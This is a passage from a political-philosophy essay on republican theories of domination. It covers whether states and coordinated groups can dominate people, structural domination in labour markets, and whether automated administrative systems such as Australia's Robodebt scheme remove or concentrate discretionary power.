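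If only agents can dominate, a state can dominate people (imperium) only if it is an agent. Pettit and Kolodny, who disagree about much else, agree that it is. Kolodny's reason is that a state decides and acts in a coordinated and structured way, which he thinks is enough to give it a will.

### The state against the six conditions

Suppose a journalist applies to renew her passport. The state represents who she is and what she has written in a register of citizens and a file on her articles. Its statutes and budgets set its goals. The legislature decides who may hold a passport, a ministry applies the rules, and border officers act on the ministry's list. If she proves that officials confused her with someone of the same name, the ministry can correct the file and the officers will let her through. The state therefore meets the conditions of representation, motivation and rationality in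 the same way as a company that corrects a personnel file.

States are unusually well equipped to interfere with people intentionally. A criminal statute specifies what kind of person it covers, what they may not do and the penalty, and the police and courts then apply it to named individuals. A state can also answer for itself, at least as well as a company can. It hears appeals, gives reasons for its rulings, and binds itself by treaties.

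Pettit distinguishes three discretionary powers that a state may have: to confine people within its borders, to treat like cases differently, and to choose as it pleases which laws to impose on everybody. The journalist's state has all three if it can stop citizens from leaving, deny a passport to her in particular because of her articles, and rewrite the passport law whenever it likes. Pettit does not count it against any one state that everybody has to live under some state, since no state chose that, but a state that stops its citizens from leaving has chosen to do so.

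Constitutional rights, independent courts and elections can each reduce this discretion. They cannot give every citizen the decisions she wants, and Pettit doesn't require this. His test is whether a citizen who faces an unwelcome decision, such as a prison being built near her home, has good reason to think it was just tough luck, and not necessarily the work of officials who were hostile or indifferent to her.

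### When the branches disagree

Suppose the legislature has given every citizen a right to a passport, the ministry refuses the journalist one anyway, and a court orders the ministry to issue it. Each of these bodies may be a group agent with consistent views. Together, they seem to hold both that she may travel and that she may not.

Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, notes that lawyers in the common-law tradition regard the state as a structure of competing bodies, not a unified agent. Drawing on List and Pettit, Gädeke answers that both the state and its organs can be agents. To be an agent, the state has to form intentions as a whole and have some means of keeping them consistent at that level.

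On this view, if the ministry obeys the court, the contradiction was only a stage in the state's reaching a decision, as when a board finds that two of its votes conflict and drops one. If the ministry ignores the court and nobody can make it comply, the state has no single position on whether she may travel, and it fails the rationality condition on that matter. It might still be an agent on other matters, such as taxes, though in a civil war it might stop being an agent altogether.

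This failure doesn't help the journalist, because the ministry can meet all six conditions by itself, and she is now subject to its will. Pettit does want branches that can obstruct one another, because he thinks the rule of law probably depends on dividing power in this way. But a court protects her only if its rulings bind the ministry, since otherwise she could win her case and still have no passport.

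### The last check

Courts and legislatures are part of the state, so something outside the state has to stop it from overriding them. Republicans give this task to citizens, who can vote, protest, disobey and ultimately revolt. In *Antipower, Agency, and the Republican Case for Global Institutional Pluralism*, Macdonald describes citizens in this role as both taking part in the state's decisions and being subject to decisions they never individually intended.

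Unlike the state, the citizens are not a group agent. As Simpson points out, their only way of settling who speaks for them, or of reconciling their inconsistent views, is political representation, which is part of the state. Republicans therefore have to say that a crowd of people with no common organisation can have power over a state. This raises the question of whom else such a crowd has power over.

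In 2011 the political theorist Keith Dowding raised a general version of this worry, which he called the coalition problem. Whatever you want to do, some group of other people could always stop you if they combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor whose students could prevent her from teaching if they all chose to. If the existence of such a potential group is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated, and there is no point in complaining about it.

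List and Pettit answered that a group can dominate only if it is a group agent. The students may all despise the professor, but they are not organised to act on it, so there is no group agent to dominate her. It would be different if they had agreed to drive her off campus after one more unexpected quiz. This answer does not solve the problem, because republicans also need unorganised citizens to be able to bring down a government.

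### Simpson's argument

Simpson used this difficulty to argue that republican freedom is impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with him alone, though any two could do it together. Suppose one master wants to interfere and the other two are kind and refuse to help. The slave is at the mercy of the kind ones, because he would suffer if either changed her mind. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated even if all three are kind, because he still has reason to stay in their favour and nothing restrains them except their own goodwill.

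A more realistic case is a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, Dalits in rural India were lynched for this. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker. But if an angry Brahmin asks bystanders to join an attack, the Dalit depends on them to refuse. Suppose that every villager then comes to reject caste, and he draws his water without fear. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and republicans deny that a master's convictions can make a slave free.

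One might reply that no single master has power over the slave when all three are kind. Kolodny has suggested a test that supports this reply. An agent has the power to interfere if interference would follow were that agent to want it while everybody else's will stayed the same. With three kind masters, it never would. But by the same test no citizen has the power to resist the government, and since the test covers only individuals and group agents, it implies that nobody does. Simpson thinks this shows that the test is incomplete. Three officials who must turn their keys at the same instant to launch a nuclear strike can do it together, though none of them can do it alone. He therefore adds a test for sets of people, based on what would happen if all of them wanted to interfere by acting together. By this test, the citizens can overthrow the government, and the three masters can overpower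 the slave.

The argument as a whole runs as follows:

1. A person is free only if something other than goodwill controls everyone who has the power to interfere with her, whether they have it singly or together.
2. The state has this power, so someone must control the state.
3. In the last resort only the people can do so, and they are not a group agent.
4. Either unorganised people have a power together just because they could coordinate, or they do not.
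5. If they do not, nobody controls the state, and it dominates everyone.
6. If they do, then for each person there is a set of others with the power to interfere with her, and only their goodwill restrains them.
7. Either way, everyone is dominated.

Giving her an equal say in what the others do would not help. A man attacked by his own gang is no freer for having had as much influence over it as every other member. Simpson also considers whether social disapproval could protect people without depending on anyone's decision. He thinks too many thieves can put up with disapproval, so other people have to back it with real penalties, and the protection then depends on what those people decide. He allows that machines might one day provide protection that doesn't depend on anyone's will. He concludes that republicans should give up the demand for external control and accept that freedom depends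 partly on the civic virtue of others.

### Latent teams

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) accept most of this argument but reject the assumption that people have a power together whenever they could conceivably coordinate.

They imagine a woman who runs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could overpower her. Suppose two of them want to attack her and would gladly do it together, but neither knows about the other. The two then lack the power to do it, rather like the man who does not know that a key in his drawer opens his neighbour's door. To have that power, each would have to know of the other's wish and know that the other knew of theirs, and they would need an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society even asking is risky, because most neighbours would be appalled.

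Lovett later introduced the term "latent team" for people who have already solved these coordination problems or are just about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea by comparing the lecture room with an expensive restaurant. A student who stood up to chase the professor out could not reasonably expect the others to follow. But when a homeless man walks into the restaurant hoping to use the toilet, each diner can expect the other diners and the staff to help remove him, even though they have never discussed it. Lovett and Pettit give the example of a Black customer in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. Every white customer knows that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will support it and will join in if he refuses.

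Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use game theory to show why strength and numbers are not enough. In their example, two people can stop a third from doing something only if both contribute. Each loses *c* by contributing, and success is worth *v*₁ to the first and *v*₂ to the second. If both contribute, the first gets *v*₁ − *c* and the second gets *v*₂ − *c*. Someone who contributes alone gets −*c*, and if neither contributes, both get 0.

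Suppose that *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both greater than *c*, so that both people would gain from acting together. The game still has two equilibria, or patterns of behaviour that neither person can improve on by changing course alone. In one, both contribute. In the other, neither does, because each correctly expects the other to do nothing, and a lone contribution would be wasted. This remains true however large *v*₁ and *v*₂ become. Ingham and Lovett say that a group lacks the ability to interfere unless its members would interfere if each of them cared enough. The diners have this ability, but the students don't, even if they are just as numerous and strong.

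The same distinction is meant to defend popular control of the state. If a government cancels an election, citizens with a tradition of protest and active civic groups can each expect others to join them in protesting. They could not expect support for attacking a random person, and the norms that lead people to protest against the government would lead them to oppose anyone who proposed such an attack. Lovett compares these citizens to drivers, who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no plan for attacking cyclists together. In Pettit's latest version, a state can make new plans for new situations, while the people have only a few ready-made plans, like lifeguards who have trained for certain emergencies.

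### How far the reply succeeds

This seems to me a successful answer to the claim that everyone is always dominated by everyone else.

 It is weaker in cases where people could combine very easily, and where the person at risk is unpopular.

Lovett and Pettit hold that the three kind masters do not dominate the slave unless they already have the shared awareness and the plan. They admit that the slave may still have good reason to fear and flatter the masters, who could acquire both so quickly. On their account, he is afraid of becoming dominated. But the need to flatter was one of the main reasons for calling a kind master's slave unfree. If the three masters dine together every night, and one remark over dinner would be enough, it is hard to believe that the slave loses his freedom only when somebody makes the remark. Lovett's later definition handles this case better because it includes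 people who are on the verge of solving their coordination problems. That makes the boundary vague, but the definition still includes the masters at dinner and excludes the people in the lecture room.

The examples of the drivers and the runner also show only that a random person is safe, and the café example makes clear that a member of a hated minority is not a random person. Kolodny objects that the people could harm someone just by ceasing to check the state, which would then do the persecuting for them. Pettit replies that having a plan for checking the state does not give the people a plan for ceasing to check it. He is right that the citizens may have no way of deciding together to stop, but they can fail to protect someone without a joint decision. If the government knows that each of them would stay at home while it deported the minority, nobody is checking its power to do so.

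In that case the state dominates the minority, and we need not count the citizens as a further dominator. But the minority's freedom then depends on whether other people would come to its defense. Their willingness to do so is much of what Simpson meant by civic virtue. Lovett and Pettit would say that norms and institutions make people willing, though norms consist largely of what people are prepared to do and to tolerate.

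Ingham and Lovett come closer to Simpson on this point than they may have intended. They regard a power as sufficiently constrained if we can ignore the motives that would lead anyone to use it. We can ignore a motive if nobody would act differently once it became common knowledge that the motive was absent. A husband with a legal power to stop his wife from working fails this test, even if she is certain he would never use it, because employers who are less certain may not recruit her. But the villagers who have rejected caste could pass it, since everyone at the well already behaves as though an attack were out of the question. If so, moral conviction can make people free after all, provided it is so widespread that everybody takes it for granted.

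The reply also broadens the claim that only an agent can dominate, because it allows a dominator to be a set of agents who are ready to act together. Each diner is an agent who knows what the others will do, and together they can eject the man or let him stay. They are not a group agent, because they keep no common records and have no procedure for revising their views or for pursuing any goal beyond keeping certain people out. Pettit used to deny that a team of this kind has a will, but he now sets that restriction aside. The broader claim excludes consumers whose separate purchases move a price, but it might include many copies of one AI model if each could count on the others to act alike.

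### Whether a state can be dominated

A state may itself be at the mercy of a stronger neighbour or a lender. In *Republicanism*, Pettit held that only individual people are ever dominated, even when the domination targets a group, but he has since written about the domination of states. Gädeke sets out three ways of understanding it. On one view, a group is nothing but its members, so a dominated state is only a figure of speech. On another, a group has a mind of its own, independent of its members. A state could then be dominated without any of its citizens being dominated, and republicans, who care about individual freedom, would have little reason to object.

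Gädeke prefers a position based on List and Pettit's account, in which a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes but can differ from them. On this view, whoever dominates a state dominates its citizens as people who reason and decide together. A citizen cannot choose by herself to have a free public health service, just as a violinist cannot choose by herself that an orchestra will play Mahler's Fifth. If a foreign lender can make the state cut its spending, the citizens lose a choice they could only make together, even if each is as free as before in her private life.

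This account explains well who has the complaint, but it gives no reason to deny that the state is dominated too. A state has choices, and if another agent can attach penalties to them at will, the state fits Pettit's definition as well as an employee does. Pettit now says he is happy to assume that the domination of a collective matters, if it does, because of its effect on the individuals in it, which is compatible with saying that the collective is dominated.

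Dictatorships are a harder case, because their citizens have little or no part in the state's decisions. Pettit has argued that only states that represent their people have a claim against outside domination. On one reading, this is because a foreign power that controls a dictator dominates only the dictator's government. Gädeke replies with the example of a small country that has a brutal dictator and a far stronger neighbour. Guerrillas overthrow the dictator and try to set up a free state, but they can do so only as long as the neighbour approves or doesn't care. Gädeke concludes that the neighbour had power over the people all along, because it could prevent them from taking control of their own institutions. On this view, the neighbour dominated the people as a group agent, or at least a potential one.

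People who are only potentially organised can be dominated even though they cannot dominate, because a dominator has to be able to interfere now, whereas the dominated party needs only to have options that someone else could take away. Whether the neighbour dominated the people before the revolt therefore depends on whether they had such an option then. If they were ready to revolt and the neighbour could have crushed them, it already dominated them. If they were too frightened or divided to revolt at all, it is more accurate to say that they would come under the neighbour's power once the dictator fell. Gädeke would not accept this qualification, and holds that people who share institutions they cannot leave always retain some power to remake those institutions.

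Pettit has also suggested that dominating an oppressive state can be justified if it makes that state's people less dominated. Gädeke objects that domination is a continuing relation, so an outside power cannot use it for one good purpose and then end it. The outside power would decide for itself whether its control was helping the people, and when to give it up.

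## A market with no one in charge

Suppose the warehouse worker resigns with two months' savings. No employer can now change her hours or dismiss her. She can refuse any one job, but not all of them, because she will have to work for somebody once the money runs out. If domination requires a dominator, it is hard to say who hers could be during those two months, since no company employs her and nobody decided that she in particular should have to look for work.

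Some theorists say she suffers structural domination, which they attribute to laws, markets or norms rather than to any particular agent. They disagree about whether there are dominators behind the structure.

### Having to have a master

In *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth*, Gourevitch (2015) finds the idea in the Knights of Labor, the largest organisation of workers in nineteenth-century America. The Knights wanted to replace wage labour with cooperatives owned and run by the workers. In 1887 they led a strike of mostly black sugar workers around Thibodaux, Louisiana, many of whom worked for their former slave masters. The state militia broke the strike, and white vigilantes then spent three days killing strikers and their families.

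The Knights objected to low pay and to needing an employer at all. A writer in their journal complained that the worker "cannot produce without giving himself a boss or master". Gourevitch finds three complaints in their writings. The worker needs a job before she has spoken to any employer, the employer can use that need to dictate the terms, and once she starts work she has to obey orders that weren't in her contract. Gourevitch calls the first structural domination.

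The Knights began by observing that a merchant who dislikes today's price can keep his goods until it rises, but a worker selling labour has to eat in the meantime. The labour leader George McNeill told Congress that nobody less than two or three months from starvation was in a condition to make a contract. The warehouse worker is right at that threshold. A union can help her hold out by paying her from its members' dues, but only for a limited time.

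The warehouse worker's need to eat is natural, but her need to find an employer depends on who owns the land and the warehouses, which people settled by making and enforcing laws. The Knights compared the wage worker with an independent artisan, who also had to work but could live by selling what he made with his own tools.

### Many masters

Gourevitch thinks the worker is dominated by a great many people, namely all those who defend a distribution of property that leaves most others without any. He does not think the market itself is an agent. In *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013), he had already argued that neo-republicans lack an adequate conception of this kind of domination.

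*Up Close and Personal* explains Gourevitch's argument with the example of a Roman slave. The slave had one owner, but slavery also needed citizens who would uphold the law, catch runaways and resist demands for abolition. He concludes that the slave was subject to the wills of all these people, and so had "many masters". The worker is likewise subject to everyone who owns productive property and is willing to defend the system that lets them keep it.

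Most of these owners have never heard of her, so Gourevitch has to loosen the condition that a dominator must be able to interfere intentionally. According to *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (Bryan 2022), Gourevitch requires only that owners intend to defend unequal private ownership. The stricter condition separates domination from misfortune, and the looser one still does so to some extent, because people defend property laws on purpose.

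This view counts too many people as dominators. *Up Close and Personal* challenges limiting the list to owners, since a think-tank employee who writes in praise of free markets also helps to keep the system going, and so does a worker who believes in upholding property law. If the warehouse worker believes in upholding it too, she would seem to be among the people who dominate her.

It is also hard to show that the many masters meet the discretion condition. A slave-owner can free a slave, but if a shareholder turns against private property and gives away her shares, the warehouse worker will still need a job. No single owner can release the worker, and a large number of owners have the power to do so together only if they are in a position to coordinate, as a latent team is. In Louisiana in 1887, many of the strikers' masters were in that position. The judge who put the strikers under martial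 law had also organised the vigilantes, and the planters, the militia and the armed citizens could rely on one another. The strikers therefore had many masters, some of whom can be named. It is harder to say that a warehouse worker's masters include several million people whose pension funds each hold a few shares in the company.

### Whether competition leaves the employer a choice

Another criticism of the republican view is that it identifies too few dominators in the same market. The political theorist Michael Thompson considers a factory owner who may dismiss his workforce and move abroad, where labour is cheaper. Pettit would say that the owner dominates his workers because the decision is his. Thompson replies that the economy will probably force the owner to move, whatever his moral character, so the workers depend less on him than on the system he operates in.

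*Up Close and Personal* uses this to argue that employers do not dominate their workers at all. To dominate them, a capitalist must be able to choose how to treat them, but the market leaves him no choice except to extract as much from them as he can.

The paper replies first that even if competition fixed every decision that affects profit, an employer would still be free to make many that don't. He could sexually harass his workers or pressure them about their politics at little cost to the firm, so they would still be at his mercy. The paper also denies that competition fixes even the economic decisions. Discretion requires an acceptable alternative, which the paper, following the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, takes to be one that would not push the chooser's well-being below some minimum. A worker who must take a job or starve has no such alternative, but an owner who could stay where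 he is and earn less usually does. The paper grants that market pressure is the best guide to what employers will do, but predicting what they will do doesn't establish what they can do.

Both replies work well for an owner with money to spare. The second is weaker when the agent is the company itself, because it isn't clear what a company's well-being would be. The nearest equivalent may be its survival. A haulage firm that would go bankrupt within a month if it raised wages by 5% has no acceptable alternative to paying the current rate, much as a state has none to continuing to exist. The firm lacks discretion over pay but has plenty over whom it dismisses and how its supervisors behave. So an employer can dominate a worker in some matters even if it has no discretion in others.

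### When nobody sets the wage

Suppose the town has fifty warehouses in this position. None can pay more than the going rate without closing, and any that paid less would lose its staff to the others, so nobody decides what the worker earns.

Robert Taylor, a republican defender of markets, regards having no one in charge of a market as a kind of freedom. According to Bryan, Taylor thinks that strong competition, grants of capital and easy exit from jobs would together prevent any employer from imposing its will on anyone. Lovett and Pettit have also treated free exchange in competitive markets as a model of non-domination.

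William Clare Roberts reads Marx as supporting the opposite conclusion. On his reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, market forces do to everyone something like what a master does to a slave. A slave's view of what to do counts for little because the master decides. Producers may have views about what is worth making, but they must make whatever is most profitable or lose their place to those who do. Nor can they contest this arrangement from within, since a better or cheaper product only sets a new standard for the others to meet. Owners as well as workers are therefore subject to market forces.

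The analogy describes well how much the market can control, but the market falls well short of the conditions for being a dominator. It comes closest on representation, because wages vary with something in the world, as the table-top robot's internal states do. The wage for forklift drivers, for example, falls when more of them are looking for work. But the robot's states served its goal of keeping the cylinders upright, and the market has no goal that wages serve. If the state caps rents, some landlords will find ways around the cap, but the goal of making money is theirs, not the market's. Lovett and Pettit borrow Hobbes's word "multitude" for consumers, who move prices without any joint purpose. A boycott is different because its participants coordinate to hurt a particular seller.

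The market has no goals, so it has no attitudes to keep consistent and cannot intend to interfere with anyone. It also cannot choose to spare the worker, so a rise in the going rate next week would be luck rather than a favour to her.

Even so, Bryan notes that people in markets do something that looks like flattering a master. In 2017, 238 American cities competed to host Amazon's second headquarters, with offers that included tax breaks, a private airport lounge and new street names. *Up Close and Personal* treats this as a difficult case, because most of the cities had no existing relationship with Amazon that could count as domination. Its answer is that they were inviting one. That seems right, and it also explains the flattery, since the cities were trying to please a company that could say yes or no, which a labour market can't do.

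### The mugger in the park

Gädeke approaches structure through an example in which a mugger points a gun at you in a park at dusk and demands your valuables. On Pettit's view, the mugger dominates you, because even someone who generally has little power can dominate by taking advantage of a passing opportunity.

Gädeke thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the power to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger dominates everyone in the park whom he has noticed and could shoot, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him, which seems like too many people. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, domination depends on what he does, which contradicts the theory's central claim that unused power counts.

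Gädeke's solution is to look at what supports the mugger's power. In a society that protects everyone equally, he succeeds only because nobody else is around, and he faces punishment if the police catch him. Gädeke calls this an opportunistic capacity and denies that it amounts to domination. Now suppose the society is sexist and treats robbing women as normal. The mugger's power over women no longer depends on an empty park, since he could rob them in front of witnesses and get away with it. He then dominates the women he has noticed, but not the men, although his gun is equally dangerous to both.

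If a woman is hiding behind a tree and the man hasn't seen her, no man has power over her just then. But she still lives under norms that make her an easy target and give her little say in how others interpret what happens to her. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. Most of the people who sustain it are not dominators themselves. They include anyone who repeats the norms in daily life, like the theorist Sharon Krause's mother, who told her daughter to take smaller, more ladylike steps.

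The account handles some cases better than Pettit's does. In the encyclopedia's example, a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slave-owner. The owner is at his mercy for a few minutes, yet it would be strange to call the fugitive the dominator in their relationship. Pettit could say that each dominates the other in a different respect, but this leaves out that the authorities will hunt only the fugitive.

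But social backing seems too strict a requirement for all domination. Suppose a kidnapper keeps someone in a cellar for ten years in a society that would punish him severely. Gädeke regards a long kidnapping as at most a limiting case, and would ask why the neighbours noticed nothing and the police failed to respond. Sometimes the answer may be prejudice or neglect. But if the kidnapper is just good at hiding what he does, his captive still has to obey and please him every day, as a slave would. Gädeke has identified a serious wrong that often accompanies domination, but a person can have a master whom society does not support.

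### Do structures dominate, or only help?

Gädeke does not treat the system as a master either. She says it has no power beyond the agents acting within it. But Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, argues that institutions themselves dominate people. On this view, the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. According to the encyclopedia, Hasan holds that individuals as such never dominate.

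Republicans reply that structures help agents to dominate people rather than dominating anyone themselves. Slave law gave owners the power to dominate, but it was the owners who did so. Hasan calls this the facilitation view. Lovett and Pettit accept that structures can be said to dominate "in a derived sense", because structures facilitate domination in the basic sense. They add that many people who dominate no one can still share responsibility for domination. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act, for example, helped to keep people enslaved without being anybody's master.

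*Up Close and Personal* makes a similar point about marriage in nineteenth-century Britain, where the law gave every husband great power over his wife. A husband who campaigned for reform still dominated his wife. A bachelor who defended the law had no wife to dominate, but he deserves more blame than the husband. Denying that a person or a law is a dominator therefore doesn't excuse either.

Hasan objects that the facilitation view makes domination independent of its social conditions, so that a slave-owner would be essentially no different from a bandit in an alley. Republicans can accept that both have someone at their mercy and still say that the slave-owner's power is far worse, because it lasts for life and the law will return anyone who runs away.

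The case of a worker between jobs is a better objection to the facilitation view. She already cannot refuse all employers, and a future employer's power cannot explain an inability she has now. Pettit distinguishes between an agent who is able to interfere with you and the possibility that such an agent will appear. By that distinction, she is only at risk of domination, even if she is almost certain to be dominated later.

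This does less damage to the facilitation view than it seems to, for two reasons. The first is that the Knights' own remedy fits the view. In an economy made up of cooperatives, a person without land would still have to join some enterprise, but she would share control of it. If that would satisfy the Knights, their main objection was to having to work for a master. The second reason is Gourevitch's criticism of a universal basic income. He says that threatening to quit is not credible in small disagreements, so workers with a basic income would still have to put up with a great deal. As *Up Close and Personal* remarks, that is a complaint about the power of particular employers.

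The other reason is that an agent is already involved. If the worker starts growing vegetables on someone else's empty field, the police will remove her. The state enforces the property law that sends her back to the job market, and it can change that law. The state is the kind of agent that can dominate her, and whether it does depends on how far she and other citizens control it.

### Power without a will

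The facilitation view still leaves something out. A woman in Gädeke's sexist society might work and live only with other women, so that no man has power over her. Even if the state has repealed every sexist law, people still take her less seriously than a man, and for Pettit that counts only as a danger that some man will come to dominate her. In *Replies*, Kolodny reports an argument by Elena Icardi that his own theory misses an objectionable inequality of power where there is no identifiable dominator, and that Gädeke's concept of systemic domination can identify it. A republican can call the woman's position unjust, but one who makes non-domination the test of freedom must also say that she is free, unless her position counts as domination.

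Saying that structures can dominate people creates a bigger problem. A market cannot give or withhold permission as the kind master does, so if it dominates, we need another account of what is wrong. Bryan proposes that the wrong is depending on others' cooperation on terms that take no account of one's interests, and says that this can happen even between people who do not know of each other. That is a hardship, but nearly everyone who trades with strangers experiences some of it. It is also too broad to require only that people made the structure and could change it, since people also make new machines, and a machine that puts skilled weavers out of work does not become their master. Gädeke's criterion is better because it requires the structure to systematically empower some people and disempower others. This identifies a distinct wrong, unequal standing, and it seems clearer to call it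 that than to use "domination" for both this and the master's power.

Pettit distinguishes the person who has done wrong from the person who should hear the complaint, so people dominated by a structure may still have someone to complain to. When new technology makes people's skills worthless, he says, there may be no offender, but they can still complain to the state, which is able to put things right. The warehouse worker can also complain to the state, whichever theory is correct.

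The theories differ most over an entity that has great power over people but is not an agent. If only agents can dominate, such an entity cannot, however powerful it is, and we have to look for someone who controls it or could change it. Suppose a company lets a lottery decide whom it lays off. The workers are still under the company's power, since it can cancel the lottery. But if the draw went on every year and nobody could stop it, a theory that only agents can dominate would count the workers as less dominated than when a manager chose. They would no longer have to flatter a manager, which is some improvement, but they could lose their jobs just as easily.

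If structures can dominate, the lottery might dominate people, but its power alone would not be enough. For Gädeke, it would have to belong to a set of norms and practices that lowers some people's standing, for example by entering only immigrants in the draw. She sets aside deities or aliens so powerful that they would need no support from human practices, because she regards status and domination as social practices between humans. Pettit's definition has no such restriction, so such a being could dominate people if it met the conditions of agency and could choose whether to interfere.

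## Automated officials and algorithmic managers

When her savings run out, the warehouse worker may apply for unemployment benefit. A clerk who dislikes her can ask for another document or decide that she left her last job without good reason, so she has an incentive to be polite however the clerk treats her. If a computer program checks her records against the rules and pays her within a minute, she doesn't have to please anyone at the benefits office, so the program seems to have made her freer.

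Governments use computer programs to assess claims and detect fraud, and companies use them to assign work, set pay and dismiss people. The programs apply rules or scores to people without forming aims of their own. Unlike a market, each program has an owner, who can usually change it or switch it off. So we need to ask both whether the program dominates anyone and whether someone dominates people through it.

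### Replacing the clerk

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) make the republican case for such programs. They use the phrase "rule by automation" for anything that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or judging the law, from red-light cameras that issue tickets to algorithms that decide bail.

The argument starts from a familiar weakness in the rule of law. Republicans want people to be governed by laws rather than by the wills of officials. But an official has to decide whether a law covers a case and what follows, so the citizen depends on that official's decision. Pettit thinks this discretion is harmless if citizens can contest the decision and have abuses punished, and if the official is trustworthy by local standards. Citizens must also have equal influence over the laws that bind the official, and those laws must rest on reasons that everyone can accept.

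Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. Suppose the citizens of a democracy adopt a law that lets the police search anyone they reasonably suspect, and lets anyone complain afterwards. "Reasonably suspect" is vague, so the authorities will often defer to the officer. A person stopped in the street is still subject to that officer's will, good or bad.

Pettit could reply that somebody has to have this discretion, because unenforced laws would leave citizens free to dominate one another. Sparks and Jayaram answer that a machine can often do the job. They argue that a machine has no will and is not an agent, so it cannot dominate. It also follows its rules in every case, which makes its decisions consistent and, if the rules are open enough, predictable. And it has no moods, so its decisions don't depend on whether people have shown it enough respect.

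### Whether the program is an agent

On List and Pettit's account of agency, automated systems may qualify as very simple agents. The table-top robot met their conditions with only a state that tracked the cylinders and a state that set its goal. Benefits software likewise keeps a record of each claimant's income, corrects it when a new payslip arrives, and adjusts the payment until it matches what the rules allow.

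The program also comes closer than the robot to interfering with people on purpose, because its records are about people. Suppose it suspends a claimant's benefit when she misses an appointment. It has data on who will be penalized and what she did. But it only changes a database entry from "active" to "suspended". The people who wrote the rule, not the program, understand that this will leave her without money for rent and may make her turn up next time.

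Sparks and Jayaram are still right that the program does not dominate her, but the better reason is that it has no discretion. When the rule requires a suspension, the program cannot exempt her. The same is true of a fraud-detection model trained on past cases, even if it gives two similar claimants different scores for reasons its developers can't explain. It cannot score someone as high-risk and then decide to overlook the score.

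In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram set aside highly advanced AI that has something equivalent to a will, so AI systems that plan and pursue goals over many steps need separate treatment. An ordinary automated official has no discretion, which raises the question of who does, as it did with the jailer whom a kidnapper forces to stand guard.

### Tools of human power

Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that an automated system merely passes on the will of whoever designed or installed it. Officials who used to decide case by case could build their own priorities into the software and get the same results.

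Their first reply is that this would still be an improvement. A rule fixed in advance may express an official's will in general, but not his will about a particular claimant. They quote Lovett, who argues that even members of a subordinate group gain something from public rules, because they know where they stand, can plan, and need not curry favour as long as they follow the rules.

They accept that many republicans would want more than this, so their second reply sets conditions modelled on Pettit's conditions for laws. The people's representatives should introduce the system, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan algorithm that met none of these conditions would encode the bankers' interests. They also admit that an appeal to a human official brings back discretion. They suggest that appeals could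 be automated too, but that automating just the first decision would already help, because a wrong decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it.

The first reply is a good one about the clerk, but it assumes that the people who write the rules have no more power than before. Automation often gives them more. A minister who wanted to pursue half a million people over old benefit payments would once have needed many clerks, who cost money and might object, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Software removes this modest check on government. The claimant may then have one much stronger master in place of many petty ones.

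### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. Their entitlement depended on what they had earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a much longer period, often a whole year. If a person didn't supply payslips or other proof, the scheme spread the total earnings evenly across the fortnights.

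Suppose a student earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then stopped working and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and would demand that she repay money she had been entitled to. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips from several years before. Staff had previously looked into such mismatches themselves, for instance by asking the employer.

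In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. When the same court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people on this basis. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

The software only divided and compared, so it had no discretion, and staff who dealt with the public had little. The discretion lay with the ministers and senior officials who adopted the method and kept it going. The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, and that cabinet was nevertheless told the proposal needed no new legislation. The government's decision to stop averaging in 2019 is further evidence that it could have stopped earlier.

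People could challenge their own debts more easily than they could challenge the scheme. They could ask the department to reassess a debt and then appeal to a tribunal. Some tribunal members ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department could have brought the question before a higher body by appealing against these rulings, but it did not, and it kept using the method on everyone else. A successful appeal therefore cancelled one person's debt without limiting the government's power over other people.

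Robodebt fails Sparks and Jayaram's conditions, so their theory does not excuse it. It also lacked the benefits that Lovett expects from rule by public rules, because nobody had told claimants in advance that the government would average their income, and the demands reached back years. The case suggests that the conditions matter far more than the automation. Where citizens control the rules and can contest how officials apply them, officials have little discretion left for a machine to remove, but automation can greatly increase the government's power over citizens who lack that control.

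### Nobody to blame

The second objection Sparks and Jayaram discuss is that domination can exist without a will, so removing the official's will may not help. Gädeke's systemic domination is one example. Another is Vincent Chiao's view that slave law is objectionable because it declares the slave the master's inferior, not because it exposes the slave to possible interference.

Sparks and Jayaram answer by turning from freedom to equality. They argue that a machine cannot be anyone's social superior, and that it cannot apply a rule in bad faith because it has no ends of its own to serve. They draw on Kolodny, who sees an advantage in people inheriting many of their laws, because nobody has continuing social relations with the dead and so the dead cannot rank above anyone. Sparks and Jayaram think automation extends this advantage to enforcing the law.

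Apart from the problem of officials who lord it over the public, a program can lower some citizens' standing relative to others. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas 2025) discusses a system that the Dutch authorities used to help decide on childcare benefits, which was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks. A designer can tell such a system to ignore nationality, but that may not be enough. In another of Maas's examples, a bank's system learns to reject applicants from a particular postcode because most earlier applicants from there did not get loans. Such a system can help to keep these applicants below their neighbours even though it does not rank above them itself.

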